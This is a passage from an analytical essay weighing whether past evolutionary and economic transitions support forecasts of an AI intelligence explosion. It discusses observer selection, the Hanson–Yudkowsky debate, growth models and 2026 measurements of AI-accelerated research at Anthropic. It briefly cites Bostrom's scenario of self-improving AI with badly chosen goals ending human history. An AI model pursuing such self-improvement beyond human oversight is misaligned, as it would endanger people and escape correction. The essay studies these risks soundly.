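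In the comments on the forum post, Finnveden considers two planets and gives even odds to an extinction risk of 50 percent or 10 percent per period. Someone who has survived the first period should lower the probability of the higher risk from 50 percent to 35.7 percent under self-indication, or to 38.5 percent under self-sampling. Survival is therefore evidence of lower risk under both assumptions. It would be uninformative only if the reference class were limited to people at the same stage of history, and neither Finnveden nor another commenter, Trammell, knew of anyone who had argued for such a class.

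But there were no people to include before observers existed. Every observer who looks back on the first four billion years is a survivor of them, so under self-sampling in a large universe, we still can't learn anything from that survival about dangers that are equally great everywhere. Thomas avoids this conclusion only because he doesn't rely on self-sampling. He holds that in ordinary situations we should match our expectations to known chances, without first working out how many observers each outcome would produce.

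One can also avoid the problem by using a fact that observers' existence didn't depend on. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) does this for cosmic disasters that destroy planets. If these were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early. Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which rules out, with 95 percent confidence, an average interval between disasters shorter than 2.5 billion years. Thomas thinks this step is unnecessary, and gets a stricter limit of 4.5 billion years from the fact that no such disaster has happened to Earth.

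Surviving only five transitions is weak evidence that the next will be safe. If each had the same probability *r* of ending life on its planet, the chance of surviving all five is (1 − *r*)⁵, which is above 5 percent for any *r* below about 45 percent. If we start by treating every value of *r* as equally likely, the chance that the next transition is fatal is one in two. Counting survival as evidence lowers it to one in seven, but if survival tells us nothing, it stays at one in two. Neither figure is a serious estimate of the danger from AI, which may have little in common with the danger from earlier transitions such as sex or writing.

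Bostrom's second objection to the Panglossian view is that even if everything up to now had been inevitable, the good trend might not continue. This objection doesn't depend on observer selection. He lists self-improving AI with badly chosen goals among the technologies that could end human history. He also describes a slower route, in which people copy their minds into computers and hand over more and more mental tasks to specialized modules, because those who keep doing everything themselves can't compete. The result could be a rich and inventive society in which nobody is conscious. A law of acceleration could hold throughout such a history, so even strong evidence for the law would not show that people would survive the next transition.

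## Whether a shared cause can make up for few cases

Five cases are too few to establish a law by counting. But scientists sometimes forecast well from very few cases, or none, because they understand how something works. If the same well-understood cause made every transition speed up the search, having only five cases would matter much less.

### A forecast with no precedent

On 2 December 1942, in a rackets court at the University of Chicago, the physicist Enrico Fermi and his team started the first human-made nuclear chain reaction. Yudkowsky describes the event early in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), adding that he doesn't mean it as an analogy for AI. The team had stacked bricks of uranium and graphite into a large pile. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which may split other atoms. The important number is *k*, the average number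 of new neutrons that one neutron leads to. If *S* neutrons enter the pile in each generation and *k* is below 1, the total settles at

*S*(1 + *k* + *k*² + …) = *S* / (1 − *k*)

The total is ten times *S* when *k* is 0.9 and a hundred times *S* when *k* is 0.99. If *k* is 1 or more, the total grows without limit.

A neutron-absorbing rod held back the reaction, and the team pulled it out six inches at a time. After each pull, the neutron count rose and then levelled off. Fermi then ordered the rod out another twelve inches and predicted that the count would keep climbing, though anyone extrapolating from the earlier readings would have expected it to level off again. The count doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later.

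The physics also explained how fast the reaction grew. The pile had a *k* of 1.0006, but about 0.6 percent of the neutrons came out late, and without them *k* was 0.9946. The reaction could therefore grow only as fast as the late neutrons arrived. If the prompt neutrons alone had given a *k* of 1.0006, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second, and the 14 doublings that took 28 minutes would have taken 1.4 seconds.

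Fermi had good reason to trust his forecast. Physicists had learned about neutrons and uranium from other experiments, and the same physics governed every brick in the pile. He had also calculated that the pile would reach the critical point between the 56th and 57th layers, so the result could have proved him wrong. A law of optimizer transitions would need similar support: evidence for the mechanism besides the transitions, reason to think the same mechanism operated in each, and predictions that could fail.

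Yudkowsky thinks we know far less about AI than Fermi knew about uranium. Researchers have no good measure of how hard it is to improve a mind's algorithms. He hopes only to answer rougher questions, such as whether an AI that reinvests its gains would have something like a *k* above 1.

### Deep causes and surface analogies

In 2008 Yudkowsky distinguished sharply between reasoning from resemblance and reasoning from causes. A computer chip adds because its designer understood addition well enough to prove that the circuits would carry it out. Whether its parts look like the beads of an abacus doesn't matter, and the chip would work just as well if nobody had ever made an abacus.

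Resemblance can still support predictions. According to *The Outside View's Domain*, a dialogue from the same year, someone who has watched many people sleep can expect the next person to sleep for about eight hours. They should be less confident about a cat, and the comparison between sleep and death is weaker still.

By this standard, no one could have predicted the origin of life by comparing it with earlier events. In *The First World Takeover*, Yudkowsky imagines a spirit that had watched the universe for nine billion years before the first replicator. Nothing in those years resembled natural selection, so the spirit couldn't have extrapolated from them to animals such as squirrels. It would have had to work out what a pattern that copies itself, with errors, would eventually do. Yudkowsky admits that in the spirit's place he might have expected the replicators to reach the walls of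 their tidal pool and stop. This weakens the example. We can explain the origin of evolution from its causes in hindsight, but that doesn't show that anyone could have forecast it that way.

He is more cautious when he uses his weak inside view, drawing only rough conclusions from causes. He applies it to Moore's law, the trend for the number of transistors on a chip to double about every eighteen months. Human engineers produce that trend. If minds that thought a million times faster took over the work, they could do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, and he would expect chips to improve faster, though he doesn't say by how much.

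In his November 2008 post *Abstraction, Not Analogy*, Hanson rejected the choice between analogies and causes. He gave the example of a hammer. We need its length and the mass of its head to calculate the energy of a blow, but its color and texture to decide whether it would look good on a wall. Comparing a hammer to a mask is therefore superficial for the first purpose and exactly right for the second. Every method leaves out most of the details, Hanson argued, so we have to choose the simplification that suits the problem. He preferred concepts from the economics of growth and innovation, which thousands of researchers had tested over decades, to Yudkowsky's new and untested theory.

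The next day, Yudkowsky replied that choosing a description already settles much of the argument. If we call human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI all "singularities", we have nearly concluded that the AI will behave like the other three. We can predict from earlier deaths that hemlock will kill Socrates. But someone who knew what one of its chemicals does to the connection between nerves and muscles could predict his death even if nobody had drunk it before.

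Hanson said he had grouped the past transitions by their sudden increases in growth. Herron's objection to selecting biological events by their consequences applies here too, because a group chosen this way can't show how often a major innovation leads to a speedup. The economists' concepts had passed many tests, but only in economies where humans did the inventing. Neither man had a tested theory of software that improves itself.

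### Hanson's test

Hanson had tried to test the theory five months earlier in *Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism*, on Overcoming Bias, by working out what it seemed to predict about the past. He took Yudkowsky to be ranking innovations by how deeply they change the search.

| Kind of innovation | Examples | Predicted increase in the growth of capability |
|---|---|---|
| A new dominant optimizer | Natural selection, human brains with culture, full AI | Largest |
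| An improvement to an existing optimizer | Cells, sex, writing, science | Much smaller |
| A design that opens the way to others | Other important innovations | Smaller still |

He first compared this ranking with five dramatic events in the fossil record. Yudkowsky discussed the same events in November, in a post called *Life's Story Continues*, and the table includes his interpretations of them.

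| Event | Billions of years ago | Yudkowsky's reading |
|---|---|---|
| First cells | 3.8 | Partly a change to the search; how to class it is a matter of taste |
| Filamentous prokaryotes (simple cells joined in threads) | 3.5 | Unimportant |
| Single-celled eukaryotes | 1.8 | Unimportant |
| Sexual eukaryotes | 1.1 | The archetypal change to the search |
| Metazoans (animals) | 0.6 | A huge new region of designs, but the same search |

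Hanson counted perhaps two of the five events as improving an existing optimizer, and none as introducing a new one. He also thought the beginning of human culture was much less noticeable than any of the five. He accepted that the fossil record is too poor for a close match, and concluded only that it doesn't strongly support the ranking.

He then turned to humans, farming and industry, for which the data are better. The three increases in growth look similar in size, but the ranking implies that the arrival of humans should have brought a much larger increase than the other two.

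Hanson also disputed the causes. Few early farmers could write, and what people wrote didn't help much with farming. He thought it more likely that people had slowly learned to manage plants and animals until they knew enough to live in one place. Scientific thinking had appeared at many times and places without starting an industrial revolution. He guessed that industry depended on networks of specialists, which could form only once the economy was large and dense enough.

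Hanson agreed that changes to the meta level are probably more powerful than others on average. But if that tendency is weak, an AI might be able to rewrite itself without the wisdom to do it well, and gaining that ability might not be among the most dramatic transitions.

### How much the test shows

Commenters on Overcoming Bias objected that human culture is very easy to see in the record. One pointed out that North America's large mammals disappeared around the time people arrived. Another noted that no rock older than human culture contains pottery or a Large Hadron Collider.

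The fossil test was also unlikely to detect a new optimizer. Natural selection began before there were cells to leave fossils, so culture was the only new optimizer the record could contain. Even by the earliest published date for its origin, culture has existed for less than 0.1 percent of the 3.8 billion years the list covers.

The eukaryotic cell is harder for Yudkowsky to explain. He dismissed both it and the filamentous prokaryotes with "Meh, so what." If Szathmáry is right that the eukaryotic cell marks the largest known discontinuity in evolution, Yudkowsky's scheme gives almost no weight to a change that mattered more than most of the changes it emphasizes.

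The comparison of growth rates is weaker evidence against the theory than it looks. The increase for humans mixes brain size with economic output, so only the increases for farming and industry are measured in the same unit and can be compared. In Hanson's reconstruction of the theory, these correspond to writing and science, which have the same rank, so the theory predicts increases of similar size. The two increases are consistent with the ranking Hanson was testing.

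Hanson was right that writing didn't cause farming, and his case is stronger than he made it. He said the two began at roughly the same time, but on the usual dates farming is about 11,000 years old and writing about 5,000, so writing came too late to be the cause. The cause of industry is less clear, because the networks of specialists Hanson credits were themselves partly a product of science.

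In the comments, Yudkowsky said that Hanson had read too much into his theory, and that he hadn't thought of farming when he listed the major innovations. He then described how farming might fit the theory. People noticed that seeds grow into plants and told their children. This didn't change how anybody thought, but it eventually allowed about a hundred times as many people to live, perhaps thinking slightly worse because they ate badly. Surplus crops led to taxes, governments, cities and specialized professions, and people in cities invented writing. Farming may therefore have affected the meta level indirectly, by multiplying the number of minds.

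This account of farming is sensible, but it makes the theory harder to test. Almost any useful invention allows more people to live or gives them more time to think. If that is enough to count as a change to the meta level, such a change will precede every speedup, and no evidence could count against the claim that these changes cause speedups. Hanson asked why anyone should expect a future change to the meta level to cause a speedup if past speedups had no particular connection with such changes.

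### What would count as faster evolution

Yudkowsky gave a fuller answer in *Observing Optimization*. He credited Hanson for trying to derive predictions of this kind, which he had not thought to do himself, but objected that population and output don't measure the speed of a search. He imagined replacing several tons of the first replicators with a few dozen modern cells. The total mass of life would fall sharply, but evolution would have jumped ahead by billions of years.

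Counting the parts of an organism doesn't work well either. He cites the biologist George Williams, who asked in 1966 how anyone could rank species by complexity. The liver fluke, a parasite, has a swimming stage, several stages inside a snail, a dormant stage on a blade of grass and an adult stage inside a sheep, yet many biologists would hesitate to call it more advanced than a mammal.

It is also unclear how a faster search would show up in the fossil record. Sex might produce more species by speeding up adaptation, or fewer by mixing genes throughout a population, which keeps it from splitting. Even the Cambrian explosion, when the main groups of animals first appear as fossils, may look more sudden than it was, because the first members of those groups differed much less from one another than their descendants do today.

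These difficulties are real, but they also protect the theory from refutation. Hanson answered that if Yudkowsky couldn't connect his concepts to the historical record, he must surely have some other data for them. Yudkowsky said that it depended on what he wanted to predict, since predicting a doubling time requires a much closer fit to the data than answering a yes-or-no question. This difference would justify a rough conclusion only if some observation could have led him to the opposite one.

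*Life's Story Continues* contains something closer to a testable prediction. Yudkowsky divides the speed of a search into three parts: how many good designs lie nearby, how many resources go into searching, and how efficiently the searcher uses them. He then estimates what happens when a population grows. Suppose that the benefits of helpful mutations follow an exponential distribution, so that large benefits are much rarer than small ones. If *m* is the average benefit, the best of *N* mutations has an expected benefit of about

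*m* × (ln *N* + 0.58)

A thousandfold increase in resources, from a thousand mutations to a million, doesn't quite double the benefit of the best mutation. Yudkowsky said that he was only estimating by eye, and that biologists could test the idea in a laboratory. But his estimate concerns the effect of a larger population on an unchanged search, and doesn't include a figure for the effect of a transition.

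Yudkowsky's attempt to sort the five fossil events shows why such a figure is hard to find. He decided that cells should count as a change to the search if sex does. He then considered counting DNA because it opened up so many new designs, and said that his abstractions were already breaking down. Hanson replied that an innovation's impact depends on many things besides how "meta" it is, including how many new designs it makes possible. By then the two were close to agreement, since Yudkowsky had already allowed for all of these factors in his account.

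### Yudkowsky's more careful version

By 2013 Yudkowsky had stopped looking for one pattern in the history of optimization. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* lists many cases in which people or evolution invested in better thinking or better machines, with very different results.

| Case | What went in | What came out |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed chess program | Exponentially more computing power | Steady gains in playing strength |
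| Computer chips | Exponentially more money and researchers | Computing power that grew faster than the spending |
| Human ancestors | Millions of years of natural selection | Better brains, with no sign of slowing progress |
| Science since 1970 | Exponentially more papers | Perhaps no more change than in the previous forty years |

Yudkowsky concludes that we shouldn't expect "some single grand law" for the returns on thinking. He also rejects the idea that each case's curve is drawn at random, so that forecasters could count which type comes up most often. Each curve reflects its own causes, and a good theory would have to explain all the curves at once, including the disappointing ones. These conclusions are a serious problem for anyone who cites him in support of a law of accelerating transitions.

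He explains his disagreement with Hanson with an argument the economist Robert Lucas published in 1976. Economists had found that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, but they had observed this while the American central bank was trying to restrain inflation. When the bank accepted more inflation to reduce unemployment, employers and workers came to expect rising prices, and the old relationship shifted. Lucas concluded that economists should model the decisions that produce a pattern, because the pattern may not survive a change in policy.

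Yudkowsky thinks that Hanson's growth modes have the same weakness. Human brains of roughly constant design did the inventing in all of them, so the pattern might not hold if a different kind of mind did the inventing. This is a good reason to distrust the extrapolation, but it doesn't tell us what the new pattern would be, just as the old relationship between inflation and unemployment didn't show what would replace it. Yudkowsky argues separately that faster, larger and better-designed minds would all increase growth. He concedes that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data.

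His discussion of human evolution shows how a known mechanism can get more out of a single case. In population genetics, a new mutation that raises its carriers' reproductive success by a small fraction *s* has the following prospects in a population of size *N*:

chance of spreading to everyone ≈ 2*s*

time needed ≈ 2 ln(*N*) / *s* generations

In a population of 100,000, a mutation with a 3 percent advantage has a 6 percent chance of spreading through the whole population and takes 768 generations to do so. With a 0.3 percent advantage, it has a 0.6 percent chance and takes ten times as long. If improvements to the brain had brought smaller and smaller advantages, brain evolution should therefore have slowed dramatically. Yudkowsky sees no sign of this, since the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* took longer than the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans.

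Biologists have good evidence for these formulas independent of human brains, so the argument is stronger than a comparison of dates. But the formulas describe reproductive success, not intelligence. If our ancestors increasingly competed by outwitting one another, a tiny mental advantage could have brought many more children. Yudkowsky recognizes this problem in the case of sexual selection, where everyone prefers the partner who seems even slightly cleverer. The argument also applies only within one era of natural selection, so it doesn't show whether different transitions have similar effects.

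He also considers whether the gain from culture could happen only once. Suppose chimpanzees pass on none of what they learn and humans pass on 1 percent. Going from nothing to 1 percent might matter enormously, because knowledge can then build up over generations, while going from 1 percent to 99 percent might add much less. Yudkowsky doubts that humans have already crossed every such threshold, and asks why printing had such large effects if most of the gain had already come from speech and writing. But he accepts that a one-time gain is hard to confirm or refute from growth records alone.

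Each optimizer transition changed the search in a different way. Sex mixed genes, for example, while language preserved skills. In Fermi's pile, every brick contributed to the same measurable quantity, *k*. Nobody has found a quantity that all the transitions raised, so "a change to the search" is a label for a group of causes and not yet a shared mechanism.

Yudkowsky proposes that each side write down the growth curves it considers possible and say which of them history rules out. All the curves would then go into a common format to show which assumptions lead to which forecasts. Eventually, researchers might assign probabilities to the surviving curves. He expects this method to answer at most a handful of yes-or-no questions. He believes history already rules out most of the regular curves that would not lead to an intelligence explosion, but he leaves the calculation as an open problem.

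### Kremer's isolated regions

Kremer's mechanism, in which more people produce more inventions, is simpler, and he found a better way to test it. He assumed that, for most of history, better technology led to more people and not to higher incomes:

growth rate of technology = *g* × population

population rises in step with technology

growth rate of population = constant × population

Here *g* is each person's contribution. World population fits the last line fairly well over most of history, but many other explanations could account for a single series. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, therefore also compared societies without technological contact with one another. Those that began with more people had faster technological change and faster population growth.

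Athenarium's *The population-technology dynamic* quotes his description of this natural experiment. The end of the last Ice Age, around 12,000 years ago, cut the Old World, the Americas and Australia off from one another. By 1500, just after Columbus restored contact, the Old World had the largest area and the most advanced technology. The Americas came next, with Aztec and Maya farming, cities and calendars. The people of mainland Australia were hunters and gatherers. Tasmania, an island slightly smaller than Ireland, lacked even the mainland's boomerangs and bone needles.

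If population had no effect, four regions would line up in this order by chance one time in 24. Discover's *Ten Thousand Years of Solitude* describes a fifth society, on tiny Flinders Island, that died out. Including it lowers the chance to one in 120. Five accelerating events also seemed unlikely to arise by chance, but a writer could choose those events. In this case, rising seas separated the regions, and the theory specified their order.

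The regions differed in other ways. The largest landmass also had the widest choice of plants and animals to domesticate, which could explain part of the ranking even if population had no effect on ideas.

Tasmania offers a closer look at the mechanism. Per Square Mile's *100,000 Years of Dramatic Population Changes* (2012) reports that skilled toolmakers settled there about 34,000 years ago, when a land bridge still connected it to Australia. By the eighteenth century, their descendants were hunting with rocks and simple clubs. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued in 2004 that the population, about 4,000 at that time, had at some point become too small to pass on complex skills. In his model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person, and most people fall short:

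change in average skill = −*a* + *b* × (ln *N* + 0.58)

The number *a* measures how far a typical copy falls short, and *b* how much the copies vary. The more learners there are, the more likely one of them is to surpass the original. If *a* is nine times *b*, for example, skills improve in populations above about 4,500 and decline in smaller ones.

Henrich's formula depends on the logarithm of population, like Yudkowsky's estimate for mutations, while Kremer's growth rate is proportional to population itself. A thousandfold larger population would grow a thousand times as fast in Kremer's model, but the same increase would add only a fixed amount to the rate at which skills improve in Henrich's. Both models predict the same ranking of the isolated regions, so comparing the regions gives good evidence that population matters but doesn't show how much. Testing a claim about the size of the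 effect for optimizer transitions would require much more detailed data than ranking the transitions would.

Other researchers have tested the link between population and technology on more cases. *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* notes that two earlier statistical studies found no support for it. Both used groups on continents, where neighbors could borrow tools and nobody knew how much contact they had. Islands are easier to compare. Around the time of early European contact, the islands of Oceania with small populations had simpler technology than those with large ones. This explanation for the two negative results would have been a weak defense by itself, but it led to a new test that the hypothesis could also have failed.

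Kremer's mechanism also helps show where the pattern should end. It requires richer societies to turn their gains into more children, and they stopped doing so when families became smaller. A forecaster who knew only the curve would have had no reason to watch family size.

### Comparable evidence for optimizer transitions

Isolated regions can provide some evidence about the most recent transitions. Every society known to have invented writing, in the Old World or the Americas, was already farming. This supports Hanson's view that farming led to writing. But the Inca ran a large empire using knotted cords to keep records, so a society could grow that large without writing as we usually understand it.

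People in all these regions had language, culture and the same kind of brain. Yet by 1500 some had built cities while others had lost tools their ancestors used. The pace of change can therefore differ greatly without any change in the basic optimizer. Yudkowsky's theory allows for this, because more people means more resources for the search. But then a speedup is poor evidence of a change to the meta level unless we know what happened to the population.

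The same comparison can't measure the effect of culture itself, because all living people inherited it from common ancestors. To measure that effect, we would need several species that had independently developed cumulative culture as rich as ours. For the origin of life, we would need a second origin, but all known life shares a single one.

Sex is easier to study because biologists can compare sexual and asexual populations directly. In experiments with yeast, sexual populations have adapted faster than asexual ones to harsh conditions, but not to mild ones. These results support the direction of Yudkowsky's claim about sex independently of the fossil record. The size of the effect also seems to vary with the environment, so a speedup measured in a laboratory over hundreds of generations may be a poor guide to the effect of sex over a billion years.

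Computer simulations could provide many more cases. A programmer can run a simulated population thousands of times, with and without recombination, and measure how long each takes to find a good design. But the programmer also decides which designs are good and how they relate to one another, which can affect whether recombination helps. It helps when useful parts from two parents work well together, and hurts when it breaks up combinations that worked. In 2008 Yudkowsky thought that genetic algorithms, which evolve solutions to problems on a computer, were still producing something closer to single chemicals than to the interlocking parts of a cell. He took this as a sign that the transition to cells may have been hard, but it could equally mean that the simulations left out something that real chemistry provided.

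## How much weight the precedents deserve in takeoff forecasts

Hanson based his forecast directly on history, assuming that the next speedup would resemble an earlier one. Most later forecasters get their main estimate from economic theory or from data on AI research. They use past transitions to decide how wide a range of outcomes to consider, or to answer critics who say that growth has never changed so much.

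### What forecasters do with the past

Karnofsky's argument starts from a loop like Kremer's, in which people produce ideas and ideas support more people. AI that could do research might restart the loop, since copying software is much quicker than raising children. He writes on Cold Takes that most mainstream growth models imply explosive growth if machines fully automate both research and the production of goods, and he thinks automating research alone would be enough. He says the theoretical case would stand even if better data showed that past growth had not accelerated in this way, but his overall argument would be somewhat weaker.

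Karnofsky also uses history to answer critics who say that transformative AI would break a long pattern of steady growth, and that anyone who predicts it must therefore meet a very high burden of proof. He replies that growth was far slower before the Industrial Revolution, so steady growth is not the normal state of affairs. He thinks this reply works whether growth accelerated smoothly or in jumps, though slightly less well for jumps. It needs only one large change of pace, so it doesn't depend on the size claim or the cause claim.

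In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a 2021 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson defines explosive growth as world output rising by more than 30 percent a year, about ten times the recent rate. He compares three readings of history. In the first, the steady growth of the last century continues; in the second, the acceleration of the last ten thousand years resumes; and in the third, nobody understands long-run growth well enough to rule out either. He therefore uses history to widen his range of outcomes, and bases his positive case for explosive growth on economic models in which AI can replace human workers.

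His other report, *Semi-Informative Priors over AI Timelines*, is about when human-level AI will arrive, not how fast progress will be afterwards. If *p* is the chance of success in the first year of trying, and *n* years have passed without success, then

chance of success next year = 1 / (1/*p* + *n*)

If *p* is 1 in 300 and the count starts in 1956, the chance of success between 2021 and 2036 is about 4 percent. Davidson's central estimate was 8 percent, because he also considered versions that count research effort or computing power instead of years. Past cases set this forecast, since he chose *p* by looking at classes such as ambitious research goals and technologies that transformed society. But he designed the method for someone who ignores nearly everything specific to AI, and it gives no estimate of the speed of takeoff.

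The research group Forethought relied on past transitions even less in its 2025 papers on an intelligence explosion. Its central question is whether AI that improves its own software would speed up or slow down. Let *r* be the number of times software performance doubles for each doubling of the total research effort behind it. If better software increases the research effort in the same proportion, and twice the effort gives twice the pace, then

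growth rate of software ∝ (software level)^(1 − 1/*r*)

Growth accelerates when *r* is above 1 and slows when it is below 1. Forethought's researchers estimated *r* from records of how quickly software had improved as research effort increased, and put it between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. One of the papers gave about a 60 percent chance that such a process would fit more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20 percent chance for more than ten years. The calculation does not use the old transitions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses history only as an illustration, in a thought experiment where the upheavals of 1925 to 2025 happen within a decade.

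| Forecast | Main basis | Role of past transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's growth modes | Speedups between earlier modes | Set the forecast |
| Karnofsky | Growth theory | Add support, and answer the charge that fast change is unprecedented |
| Davidson on explosive growth | Growth theory | Widen the range of outcomes |
| Davidson on the arrival of AI | Past research goals and technologies | Set the starting odds of arrival, not the speed afterwards |
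| Forethought, 2025 | How software responds to research effort | Illustrate the scale |

### Thorstad's objections

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024) makes the most detailed philosophical case against such forecasts. It disputes the claim that the general intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeds ours by several orders of magnitude. This is much stronger than the claim that progress will speed up. If intelligence doubled every two years, it would take 20 years to grow a thousandfold. In one of Bostrom's models, it grows that much in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

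Thorstad regards this as an extraordinary claim, meaning one with a low prior probability, and asks for correspondingly strong evidence. The precedents of farming and industry show that a growth rate can rise by a large factor, so a forecast that it will happen again isn't extraordinary, but they don't show that growth can keep accelerating through many orders of magnitude. Thorstad gives the historical example of world population, which seemed to be heading for infinity until its growth slowed.

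He also argues that good ideas become harder to find. After adjusting for inflation, American drug companies won approval for more than forty drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Research productivity in computer chips fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and the industry kept up its pace only by spending far more on research.

Diminishing returns like these don't always prevent an explosion, however. It depends on how steeply the returns fall, which differs from field to field. The chip industry needed about 18 times as much research effort to maintain the same pace, which is a little over four doublings. Over the same 43 years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times. That makes *r* about 5. If every doubling of transistors had also doubled the research effort, progress would have accelerated, even though each improvement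 was harder to find than the last. The example therefore counts against Thorstad's conclusion, although drug research looks much less promising.

Bottlenecks are a more serious problem. Thorstad points out that if nine-tenths of a process can run faster and the rest cannot, the whole process can speed up at most tenfold. Better algorithms don't remove the need to build factories, generate power or wait for experiments to finish. Hardware also has physical limits, since the smallest parts of the best transistors are only about ten atoms across.

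Thorstad's last argument is that performance grows much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, Go, weather prediction and several other fields, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains. Thorstad invited his opponents to name a measure of performance that grows exponentially. One candidate now is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* puts this measure on a logarithmic scale to make its progress approximately linear, so the horizon itself has grown roughly exponentially. Thorstad could still ask whether a system that can do tasks twice as long is twice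 as intelligent.

The philosopher David Chalmers argued that small gains in design ability lead to large gains in the systems designed. His example was Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, whereas an average person did not. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. It shows that returns were high at that point, but not that they will stay high. The transition to human culture and any measurement of AI progress in 2026 have the same limitation.

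### A worked update

The example below uses made-up numbers to show which doubts matter most in deciding how far the list of transitions should move someone who is undecided.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20 percent chance (odds of one to four) that AI research done by AI will at some point speed up AI progress at least tenfold. The forecaster then learns of five past changes to the search, each followed by a speedup. If speedups follow 95 percent of such changes when there is a law and 50 percent when there isn't, the five cases taken at face value have a likelihood ratio of about 25, as before. If what holds for the past cases also holds for AI, the probability rises to 86 percent.

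Three doubts reduce this figure.

- **Free choice of cases.** The forecaster thinks there is a 50 percent chance that whoever made the list would have found five speedups whether or not there was a law. The ratio becomes (0.5 × 0.77 + 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.03 + 0.5), or about 1.7.
- **Observer selection.** Selection distorts the dates of replicators, cells and sex too much for them to count. Only culture and science remain, and two cases give a ratio of 3.6.
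- **Doubt about the mechanism.** The forecaster sees only a 30 percent chance that whatever sped up the earlier searches also applies to AI. In the other 70 percent of cases, the list is irrelevant and the probability stays at 20 percent. The average is 40 percent, the same as a ratio of 2.6 would give.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a tenfold speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the list | – | 20% |
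| List at face value | 25 | 86% |
| Corrected only for free choice of cases | 1.7 | 30% |
| Corrected only for observer selection | 3.6 | 47% |
| Corrected only for doubt about the mechanism | 2.6 | 40% |
| All three corrections | 1.1 | 22% |

Free choice of cases lowers the ratio more than any other problem does on its own. It also limits how high the ratio can go, however many cases there are. If there is a 50 percent chance that the list would have looked the same even if the law were false, the ratio cannot exceed 2. A chance of only 10 percent still cuts the ratio from 25 to about 6.

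Doubt about the mechanism also limits the probability. If there is a 30 percent chance that the past cases are relevant, even a perfect record could not raise the probability above 44 percent. With all three corrections, the final figure is 22 percent. Dropping only the correction for observer selection raises it to 23 percent, while dropping either of the other two raises it to about 28 percent. Observer selection is the most complicated of the three problems, but ignoring it here would cause only a small error.

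A forecaster who trusts Yudkowsky's definition might think the list of cases is much less likely to be biased, and would then worry most about whether the same cause applies to AI. But to justify an estimate near 86 percent, any forecaster would need to be nearly certain both that the cases were chosen fairly and that the same cause applies to AI.

### Measurements from inside the AI companies

Until recently, forecasters had little to go on besides analogies and models. They can now look at companies where AI systems do part of the research.

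The most thorough study is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models. Over eleven weeks, METR's staff interviewed about fifteen employees of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the study.

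Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR says this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

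Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, stresses that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers and may not carry over to messier work. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Outsiders therefore have to take part of the conclusion on trust.

Even so, the result surprised some well-informed people. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz adds that, based on public models alone, one could still argue for a single jump in ability followed by the old rate of progress. Anthropic's unreleased models make that argument hard to maintain.

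Anthropic's public statements slightly understated the evidence. Its public report in August said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated from the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

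### How much of the speedup comes from AI

METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, and thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training doesn't explain the change.

Computing power is also necessary for experiments, however. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has every reason to give them more computing power as well. He uses a model by Greenblatt:

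software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If labor and research compute grow in the same proportion, labor accounts for 55 percent of the gain. Multiplying that by METR's 80 percent gives 44 percent for AI's contribution to labor, which is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half. Hanson and Yudkowsky had the same problem with farming, where a better method and a larger population arrived together. If Anthropic bought more computing power because of AI's success, one could count that part of the speedup as an effect of AI too.

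Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works in the other direction, from the overall speedup to the help that each researcher must be getting. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Her calculation has three steps:

1. Capabilities depend on training compute as well as on better algorithms. If only the algorithms improve faster, they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.
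2. Better algorithms need both labor and experiments. If the two are equally important and experiments don't increase, labor has to rise by the square of the speedup, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months the necessary increase may be about tenfold.

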